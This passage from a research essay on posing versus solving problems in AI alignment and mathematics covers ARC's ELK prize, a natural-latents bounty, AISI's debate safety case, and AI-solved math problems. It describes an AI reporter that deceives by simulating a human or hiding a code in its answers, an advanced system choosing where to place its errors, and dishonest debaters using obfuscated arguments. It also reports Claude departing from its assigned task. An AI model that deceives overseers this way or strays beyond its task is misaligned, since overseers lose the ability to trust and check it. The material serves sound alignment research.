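| Independent research, according to funders | Iterators | Connectors |

Academics also mainly wanted iterators, but they valued connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Many interviewees wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Most organisations would make an exception for an experienced connector with a strong record of good ideas, but inexperienced connectors were less welcome. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

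Small organisations did not want connectors because most had formed around the vision of one connector, who then needed people to carry it out. The work is divided within a single small team, where the founder poses the main problems and can talk to the solvers every day. The large companies wanted experienced iterators to work through a backlog of experiments and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Turning a question into an experiment is posing a problem, so a company that advertises for an iterator may well be hiring someone to do part of the posing.

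### What hiring needs can show

One reader of the MATS report objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company may want no more even if its current one is its most valuable employee. Similarly, a small organisation's answer shows how much *another* connector would help alongside its founder, but not how much its work depends on that founder. The interviews also could not include organisations that had yet to be founded, and one of the report's authors replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

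Another reader, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, pointed out that the team's most important vacancy was for managers, and that one recent paper would have been impossible without research engineers. The same author replied that one good manager makes it possible to hire five to ten more iterators. The number of vacancies is therefore a poor measure of how much each person contributes.

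When the report was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, critics objected to its scope. The report defined technical AI safety as mainly the study of current kinds of AI system, and preferred theory with a strong basis in experiment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on logical induction, replied that theoretical mathematics is plainly technical. He said people choose research on current systems for its quick feedback rather than its importance, like someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight. He wanted much more money for talented newcomers to work independently on the central difficulties, even at the expense of existing research.

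A defender of experiments replied that the most useful research would probably come from trying simple things and following up surprising results. Someone has to find ways to study questions that existing methods can't address, and a theorist who derived a testable prediction from a philosophical idea would be more likely to get funding. Deriving such a prediction seems a good test for a conceptual researcher, though some important questions may not have one yet.

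The definition matters because it excludes much of the work that this kind of survey might otherwise cover. Another critic used the example of a field in which 10,000 people study the inner workings of neural networks and ten work on MIRI's kind of theory. Nearly all the vacancies and people available for interview would be in the larger group, so the survey would find little demand for theorists whether or not the field needed them.

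MATS held another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the day-to-day work of running experiments. They had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they mainly hired people who could work with little supervision. The skill they found most essential and hardest to develop was research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, define projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

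The comparison with 2024 is only suggestive. The later interviews covered more people in policy, and MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions. The description of a connector had also changed, from someone who links theory and experiment to someone who creates an entirely new research paradigm. In a comment on the report, its author said that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, but he thought companies now wanted something like a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with excellent taste. If he is right, employers are moving towards people who can both pose and solve problems, but so far this is mostly a forecast of whom they will want to hire.

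Both sets of interviews are fairly good evidence about where a newcomer can get a job and what holds existing teams back, but poor evidence about which teams do the best research, because nobody compared the organisations' staffing with the quality of their results. For example, an organisation could sincerely report that it needed more iterators even if it had been working on a badly posed problem for years.

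Employers may also prefer iterators partly because they are easy to identify. An employer can compare candidates' papers and code, or time them on a programming test. According to yams and colleagues, the most widely accepted way to identify a good connector is for several experts to talk with the person at length, usually over weeks, and senior researchers have little time for this. In 2025, interviewees still told MATS that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

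## Alignment problems handed to outside solvers

Experienced researchers are hard to find and slow to assess, so some alignment groups have published their problems and offered to pay other people to solve them. Contact between these groups and the solvers has ranged from a contest that anyone could enter to years of joint work.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The goal of ELK is to train an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly whenever it knows the answer, even if people can't check.

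ARC's standard example is a diamond in a room with a security camera. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so the picture looks normal, but the predictor's internal state reflects the theft. ARC wants a reporter that translates this state directly and answers no. But training could produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers yes. The two reporters agree whenever the picture is accurate, so people can't tell them apart using only the answers people can check.

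The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested entries by counterexample in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022). For each training strategy, a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. The breaker may assume, for example, that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating directly, so any training method that favours simple models will produce a human simulator. ARC promised $5,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample it had published. Entrants could also argue that some of ARC's assumptions were impossible or inconsistent. A strategy that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to break.

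The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize, according to *ELK prize results* (2022). It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how similar they would be.

| Strategy | ARC's counterexample |
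|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter picks at random among the situations a human would think possible |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly | The predictor may store its beliefs as sentences, where adding "not" is a slight change |
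| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may begin to represent the world in a completely different way |

ARC first objected to the idea of rewarding answers that help another AI because a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Some entrants responded by stripping out the wording or allowing only a few possible answers. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that the video leaves open, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that overcame the first objection.

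The overlap between entries suggests ARC had explained the problem clearly, since people who had misunderstood it would probably have made more varied mistakes. But it also means most additional entrants contributed little. The companies that posted industrial problems online did best with solvers from distant fields, whereas ARC's winners included people well known in alignment, such as Abram Demski, Holden Karnofsky and Beth Barnes. They had read the same report as everyone else and had about six weeks to improve on it.

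ARC ran the contest largely to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and getting new ideas was not its main aim. It invited "dumb questions" and offered to tell anyone who emailed an outline whether they were on the right track. By that standard, the number of entrants who went on to work on ELK matters more than the number of prizes. The contest also couldn't show whether ARC had posed the right problem. ARC said that the situations in its counterexamples might never come up in practice, but an entrant who proved this for realistic systems would not clearly have met the rules.

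### The natural latents bounty

A much smaller prize led to closer contact. John Wentworth and David Lorell study how observers who think differently can still share concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers rather than observes directly. They ask when one agent can be sure that it can translate its latent variables into the other's.

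One reader's example, which the two approved, uses temperature. Suppose that a mirror fogs up and your skin gets goose pimples at about the same temperatures. If you know the temperature, seeing the mirror tells you almost nothing more about your skin. And if you have seen the mirror, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, or the other way round. Write X₁ for the mirror, X₂ for the skin and Λ for the temperature. The three conditions are

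I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

where I(A; B | C) is the information that A gives about B when you already know C, and ε is a small error. A variable that meets these conditions is a stochastic natural latent. A *deterministic* natural latent must also be almost certain once you have seen either the mirror or your skin. The exact temperature fails this test because a foggy mirror is compatible with many temperatures, but "cold enough to fog the mirror" passes.

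Deterministic latents are easier to work with but seemed less general. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error not much larger. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They would accept an error of 2ε or 3ε, but would have to use their judgement about anything much larger.

They also answered questions from people who tried the problem, though this did not always help. One of them advised a reader not to look for a latent that was a function of the observations, and later admitted that such functions were probably right.

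In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell, who had posed the problem, closed the bounty themselves. They had spent most of the four months working on it, and they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this proof. It relied on a result from their earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). There they claimed that a plausible temperature, drawn at random after looking only at the mirror, could replace the real one and satisfy the redundancy conditions with an error at most nine times as large.

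Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but when the proof appeared, they worked through it instead, hoping to improve the bound. They found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure of it, according to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026).

The proof measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It shrank all the errors towards zero and then used an approximation that works when two distributions are nearly the same, meaning that the ratio of their probabilities is close to 1. But the shrinking also reduced the probabilities, which left their ratio unchanged. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, dividing both by 1,000 makes the gap tiny, but the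 first is still twice the second.

Wentworth and Lorell had already found similar counterexamples and dismissed them as numerical error. One of the two outsiders also suspected an error at first and spent a full day looking for a mistake in the code. The outsiders persisted because they wanted numerical evidence for a tighter bound, and they eventually repeated the calculation with much more precise arithmetic. Wentworth and Lorell checked the finding at once, posted updates as they went, and helped strengthen the counterexample until it ruled out any fixed bound on that step. They were soon more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

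Two weeks later, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) gave a repaired version of the step. The KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution, so it can give little weight to an outcome that is very unlikely under the first distribution but likely under the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, so it counts such outcomes. With this measure, each of the new errors is at most five times the sum of the old ones.

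Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence changed the question as well as the proof. Lorell wrote that the new measure looked "somewhat ad-hoc" and wanted a better reason for choosing it. One reader pointed out that the KL divergence measures how much worse predictions are when they use the wrong distribution, which minds would plausibly try to avoid. If an outsider had submitted the Jensen–Shannon version for the bounty, only the people who posed the problem could have said whether it answered their question.

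Harwood and Gillen meanwhile kept looking for a proof of the original conjecture. In January 2026 they reported that they had almost proved it for a simple case, in which each observation is like a fair coin. In that case, and in the slightly larger ones they searched, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They could not prove the conjecture in general, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might do so within a year or two.

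The conjecture took seven months to prove. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean, after spending about a month trying out ways to use AI models for the work. The proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Another reader had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and the same proof worked for that version, which is good evidence that Lorell had stated the conjecture correctly. Other people, also using AI, have since reduced the constant to 96 and shown that it can't be less than 1.948.

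The conjecture is true, but the posers don't yet have what they wanted. A constant of 96 is far above the 2 or 3 the bounty asked for. Lorell called the first proof unfit "for even impolite human company" and still hopes for a simple proof that shows how to construct the latent. One contributor doubted that the problem was particularly important to the wider research programme, although it had held up Wentworth and Lorell for months.

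The posers supplied the question, the faulty proof and the first correct one. The outsiders contributed most by discovering the fault before anyone had built much on that proof. Finding the fault was not part of the bounty's terms. The $500 bounty would have paid them $25 an hour for the first 20 hours alone. Harwood's later work had funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

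### Safety case sketches

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to divide alignment into problems that specialists from other fields can solve. *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025) proposes doing this with safety case sketches. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and a sketch is an outline of one with the gaps marked.

AISI's first sketch concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and the winning strategy is supposed to be honesty. A developer would have to defend four claims:

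1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers, provided the systems play it well enough.
3. The systems will behave in much the same way once people are using them.
4. It is safe enough for the answers to be correct most of the time.

Each claim raises narrower problems. One is finding the inputs that make a model behave badly, which AISI calls "eliciting bad contexts". Some researchers can work on this while others study debate, assuming somebody will solve it. This is like stating a lemma in Lean and using it before anyone has proved it. But Tao had a complete proof when he divided up the Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, whereas AISI's argument has gaps, and filling one may change another.

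The fourth claim is an example. Learning theory might guarantee that 99.9% of a system's answers are correct, which leaves 1,000 mistakes in a million answers. The standard theory treats those mistakes as random. AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced system might choose where to make them, and 1,000 mistakes on the most dangerous questions would be far worse than 1,000 random ones. A theorist could therefore prove the guarantee that the second claim seems to need and still leave the fourth in doubt.

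AISI says that most of its questions are "parallelizable and modular", and that people can understand them without knowing the full safety case. It thinks ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only existing problems. But it also says that many of the open problems on its list are "not concrete enough to work on yet". A theorist could start at once on one item, which is whether a particular proof would still work with less accurate probability estimates. Another item is to find a formal definition of honesty that differs from mere correctness. Whoever takes that on will have to pose the problem as well as solve it, and will need to know what AISI wants the definition for.

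A commenter objected that some of these notions are too large to formalise first and apply later. The example was systematic human error. If a model of human judgement is detailed enough, every error is systematic, and defining the notion becomes as hard as alignment itself. The commenter suggested studying how AI systems could acquire such concepts safely, instead of defining them in advance.

AISI replied that it meant to assume only that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions, and to look for a form of debate that detects when errors of that size could reverse the result. In a much simpler case, a majority of 1,000 human judgements decides an answer, and up to ten of the judgements may be wrong. Ten errors could not reverse a result of 700 to 300, but they could reverse 505 to 495, so in the second case the system should report that it is uncertain. AISI conceded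 that it was still assuming a lot about people. The narrower problem is small enough to hand over, but it excludes cases where people are wrong about most questions of some important kind.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund to pay for outside research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and its staff helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers chose 60. The £27 million available works out to an average of about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) says the winners came from eight countries.

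According to *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI's alignment team can help shape projects and provide a researcher for grantees to "bounce ideas off" throughout. This is a sensible way to handle sticky information, because an economist or physicist who is new to alignment can ask questions instead of learning the whole field first.

In the projects that AISI chose to describe, specialists seem to be applying techniques they already know to worries about AI, rather than answering a list of set questions. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their topics is what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method, which Silverstein helped to develop, whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution.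 Specialists working this way may find connections that AISI would never have thought to ask about. They may also choose worries that suit their techniques, and the adviser is best placed to notice this.

It is too early to judge the fund by its results, because the first projects had run for at most ten months by December 2026, and even a good theorem would take longer to prove useful. The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 AISI said applications for a second round would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this in March. AISI later wrote on the fund's website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

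### Obfuscated arguments

Problem-posers and solvers have had their closest contact over a flaw in debate. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. They hoped a judge could supervise systems smarter than the judge, because an opponent would expose any lie.

Irving later hired Beth Barnes to test the idea with people. As he recalled in a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who hadn't seen it. Barnes repeatedly found ways for the liar to win and changed the rules to prevent them, until she reached a flaw she could not fix. The liar gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where it was. When the honest debater objected, the liar could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able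 to point to it. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

The problem gets worse with longer arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each of which rests on 100 smaller steps, and so on. After d levels, the mistake could be in any of 100^d places, which is a million when d is 3. The dishonest debater has to produce only the steps that come up in the debate, but the honest debater may have to search all of them. The judge can't reject every complicated argument, because some true claims need one. In AISI's more general statement, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one exponentially long to refute.

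Barnes's experiments improved the problem in a way that mathematics alone might not have. A theorist given the original idea in 2018 could have assumed that the debaters could find any flaw, and correctly proved that honesty wins. The difficulty arises only because real debaters have limited ability. Irving said that once the experiments had shown this, a theoretical model was easy to write down.

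Irving then worked on a solution with two theoretical computer scientists, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, and they published it in 2025 as prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, the estimator gives each a probability, and the prover chooses which to examine further. An honest estimator can thus express doubt about a long argument without having to find the mistake.

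The solution assumes "stability", roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer. AISI expects most real arguments to violate this assumption somewhere. For instance, a debater who misinterprets the question at the start will get everything afterwards wrong. AISI has therefore listed several new problems, such as showing that accidental mistakes do less damage than deliberate ones. It also wants experiments on whether AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments in practice. These may be hard to run because, according to Irving, current models can manage only a couple of turns of debate before their reasoning breaks down.

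In the same interview, a year after the new protocol, Irving said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He also expects the problem to affect other methods that use AI to help people supervise AI. So the joint work produced a much better statement of the problem, but its solution depends on conditions that may not hold. An outside theorist would have had to guess which conditions were acceptable, but Irving could judge them because he had helped to propose debate.

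### Bringing the solvers inside

In 2026 Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, left to start a nonprofit called Resolution with members of AISI's alignment team and of Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. One co-founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS. Irving described AISI's approach as a bet on building up the field, and said he was moving away from it towards a large in-house team that uses AI heavily.

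In its launch announcement, Resolution (2026) argues that different lines of research need frequent contact because one can often fill a gap that another leaves. For example, theorists may prove that a perfectly played debate is safe, but the proof is useless if training never produces perfect play, and checking this takes different expertise. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have only six exchanges. Resolution adds that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn this through long experience and close mentoring.

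People who had run a fund for outside solvers decided to work mostly with colleagues. This is mild evidence in favour of close contact between those who pose problems and those who solve them, but they also wanted a single organisation for donors to fund, better security, and access to the most advanced models, and Irving was moving back to the United States for family reasons. They were also trying to raise at least $100 million, which gave them a strong incentive to argue for a large organisation.

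Resolution still plans to divide the work of posing and solving problems, but among people who can talk every day. It mentions one research area that keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, which specialists from other parts of that field might settle. Its research directors will also have considerable freedom to choose their own topics and staff.

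## What happens when AI does the solving

Resolution plans to use AI heavily in alignment research. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI already does much of the solving, and during 2026 it settled several famous problems that people had stated precisely. Giving a problem to AI separates posing from solving, with a very fast solver, so these cases are relevant to whether to divide the work. They are only observational evidence, since AI companies choose many of the problems and mostly publicise their successes, but some have unusually full records of who did what.

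### Two hardness hypotheses

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. Nor could anyone improve on the exponent in the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP), which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network and takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists hypothesized that no method can lower either exponent, and worked out what would follow. For example, if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, and a fast method for another problem would also give a fast method for 3SUM, then the other problem has no fast method either.

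*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October, with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2%, and the enormous constants in the new method would outweigh that saving. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent, so even a tiny one was enough to refute them.

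Neither author posed or solved the question that led to the result. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to look into open problems in cryptography. One of them concerned constructions that rely on the difficulty of finding k points in a network whose connecting weights add up to zero. Claude's task was to verify and improve the constructions. Instead, it found a faster way to solve the search problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It worked without human input and wrote 16 million tokens (word fragments).

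The algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, whereas ordinary fast multiplication computes every entry. It builds on an algorithm Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which recursively breaks the product into smaller pieces. The new algorithm skips any branch of the recursion that the selected entries don't need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach themselves, but with other algebraic identities that didn't work.

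Anthropic gave them the algorithm in September under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified it and replaced one of Claude's steps with arguments specialists already knew. They also strengthened it to answer queries one at a time, which refuted three more conjectures over part of their range. They left out some slightly faster versions because those were too complicated. Once the paper was complete, an Anthropic model checked its main results in Lean.

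Specialists then had to work out what the refutation meant. For many problems, such as comparing the structures of RNA molecules, arguments that had once shown hardness now gave faster methods. Other problems lost the evidence that they were hard. For example, nobody has a faster method for deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line, but there is now less reason to think that none exists. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) showed that many hardness results survive, with almost the same proofs, under a different hypothesis. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave another fast method for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain. It also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any odd number of terms, whereas Alman and Vassilevska Williams had made no progress beyond three.

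Researchers had used the hypotheses mainly to explain why so many problems resist improvement. Claude's answer was correct and complete, but it left them needing a new explanation, so they had more problems to pose than before.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

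where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that a flow can break down, and they let the prover choose a smooth force. C is therefore not the exact opposite of A, and both could in principle be true.

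OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. In the published theorem, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region, and its speed grows without bound as time approaches 1, although its energy stays finite. Without the force, the fluid would stay at rest. The construction solves the official problem but leaves open whether a flow can break down without a force.

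The official problem allowed this answer, and Quanta Magazine reported that Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, was thrilled. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others, so it was not looking for a loophole. The result is a mild case of a solution that satisfies the problem statement but leaves open some of what people wanted to know.

OpenAI's staff gave the agents the problem statement and also directed the work, much as they would manage a large team. They gave the agents easier problems too, and nearly 100 agents solved one of them, about the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the effort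 began.

The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already chosen the strategy, which was to build a breakdown with the help of a force. Most specialists were trying something very different, and Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, described related results that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had built on the same work, just before OpenAI's announcement.

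Alpöge and Buckmaster settled the unforced case in November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new proofs by how well people had digested them:

1. The proof for the unforced Euler equations was in a form that people could read.
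2. The paper on unforced Navier–Stokes still needed proper writing up, but its strategy was clear. The proof starts from a numerical, approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and shows that an exact solution lies close to it.
3. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which an internal AI model produced, existed only as an enormous file in Lean, and mathematicians were still trying to extract its strategy.

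All three proofs settle whether the claim is true, but anyone who also wants to know why it is true has to wait, possibly a long time for the third. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that mathematicians had a similar complaint about the forced Navier–Stokes proof, though the proof had been out for only two weeks.

A poser who hands a problem to a company's AI also has to trust the company. In *No. 025*, Torres (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether his private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool had influenced the company's proof. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thought de-identified data from the two men's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule this out.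 A good handoff includes the poser's reasons and failed attempts, which are what a poser would least want a competitor to have.

### Erdős's problem lists

Paul Erdős wrote down problems all his life, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them in an online database. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), a July discussion, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that Erdős loved asking questions and didn't mind whether he was right. Some of the problems are famous, but many others have received almost no attention. Kontorovich pointed out that an AI that solves 1% of 1,000 problems has produced ten good papers, which would be a fantastic year for a mathematician.

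In March, Tao said in OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026) that AI had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of the neglected problems with little supervision, but had not really helped with those that people had studied hard. This was out of date by July, because an OpenAI model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which many people had worked on. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kontorovich said that within a week, mathematicians used the ideas in the AI's solution to settle a separate question, the sum–product problem.

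The neglected problems are better evidence about posing, because nobody had checked their wording by working on them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems that the database listed as open. Of the 200 answers that experts could grade clearly, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 (79%) relied on a reading he had not intended, which often made the problem trivial.

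Problem 728 shows how this can happen. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that

a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!

where a and b are each at least some fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. On its loosest reading, the problem lets anyone choose b = n. Both sides are then a!·n!, so the condition holds automatically. The problem becomes interesting only if a and b must also stay well below n. AI systems solved that version too, in January 2026, as Sothanaphan describes in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

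The 50 answers cover only about 7% of the 700 problems, so the 79% doesn't mean that Erdős misposed most of them. These answers make up most of the correct ones because a flawed statement is usually much easier to satisfy than a sound one. As a result, anyone who gives a machine a long list of problems and looks only at its successes will see a much higher share of misposed problems than the full list has. Famous conjectures have the opposite bias, because people tend to forget the bad ones.

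### What the cost model says about fast solvers

The cost model compared joint work with handing the problem to a specialist who solves it twice as fast. An AI that solves it 20 times as fast would take half a week instead of ten weeks. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Chance that a statement is wrong (r) | Joint, without AI | Specialist, 2 times as fast | AI, 20 times as fast |
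|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 weeks | 11.25 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| 0.375 | 14.4 weeks | 14.4 weeks | 7.2 weeks |
| 0.8 | 28 weeks | 45 weeks | 22.5 weeks |
| 0.9375 | 72 weeks | 144 weeks | 72 weeks |

The break-even point rises from 0.375 to

r = (10 − 0.5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.9375

or about 0.94. It is then faster to hand the problem to the AI unless nearly every statement is wrong.

Each round with the AI takes 4.5 weeks, four of them spent stating the problem and handing it over, so making the AI even faster would hardly help. If posers use the AI themselves and can understand its answers without help, they remove the handoff and a round takes 2.5 weeks. With r at 0.8, the expected time falls from 22.5 weeks to 12.5. The arrangement is then joint again, because one person poses the problem and supervises the solving.

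Solving a problem quickly with AI can still be expensive. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million, several times the prize, and Claude's 16 million tokens would have cost $800. Both companies used internal models, so their real costs may have been quite different.

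The model's conclusion also depends on somebody noticing every wrong statement by the end of the round. Suppose instead that people notice only a share q of them and accept the rest as solved. A round then ends with a good answer with probability 1 − r, and with a bad answer that people accept with probability r(1 − q). Otherwise the work starts again. The share of accepted answers that are bad is

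r(1 − q) / (1 − rq)

If half of all statements are wrong and people notice 80% of the errors, one in six accepted answers is bad. If people notice only half of the errors, one in three is bad. The solver's speed does not affect this share, so a faster AI produces more bad answers each year.

Fast solving can help people notice some errors in problem statements. A poser can first ask an AI for the easiest possible answer, and a suspiciously short one, such as b = n in Problem 728, suggests that the statement is too weak. This check will not catch a statement that is true and hard to prove but about the wrong concept.

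Scientists already report that checking is falling behind. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The figures are the scientists' own impressions, and Google, which sells AI, helped run the study. But the result is what one would expect if AI speeds up coming up with ideas more than it speeds up experiments.

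### Whether people will keep posing the problems

Tao expects AI to let mathematicians divide their labour properly for the first time. They have always had to be fairly good at finding problems, choosing strategies, carrying them out, checking the results and explaining them. With AI and formal verification, a person can now specialise in one of these tasks and let a machine do some of the others.

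But Tao also warned that AI is "almost too good at fulfilling a goal to the letter". A mathematician who asks for a proof may really want people to struggle with the problem, find examples and connect it with other work. Tao compared this to visiting a waterfall. Hikers may see wildlife, meet other walkers and spot somewhere better to go next time, but a helicopter takes people only to the waterfall. When people did all the solving, a vague goal was good enough because anyone who pursued it would also achieve the related goals.

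Mathematicians disagree about how long choosing problems will remain a human job. In the July discussion, Steven Strogatz, one of the hosts, thought AI would obviously come to ask questions that mathematicians find interesting, and said people's better taste was only a short-term advantage. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, wanted evidence for this. He accepted that "anything you can hill climb, it can hill climb", meaning AI can improve at anything people can measure and give it enough examples of. But mathematicians also train students for situations unlike any they have seen. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study thought working with machines would change what mathematicians value, so whether AI can do what they value today may be the wrong test.

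The hardness hypotheses provide some evidence for Strogatz's view. The employee asked Claude to verify and improve the cryptographic constructions, and Claude instead attacked the assumption they rested on, which mattered far more. This counts as posing in the sense of choosing a question, although other people had stated the assumption long before and already knew why it was important. It is also a single case, and nobody writes a paper about a model that leaves its task and finds nothing. In the experiment where strangers carried out research ideas, the AI ideas lost much of their appeal in practice, but they came from a 2024 model.

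AI can already produce some good questions, but it is less clear who can identify them. Tao said that it is easy to check whether an object has a given property, but much harder to check a definition or an overarching theory. An AI might suggest a hundred conjectures or strategies, and only an expert could give an informed opinion on them. If so, people will still have to choose among questions even when they no longer have to come up with them.

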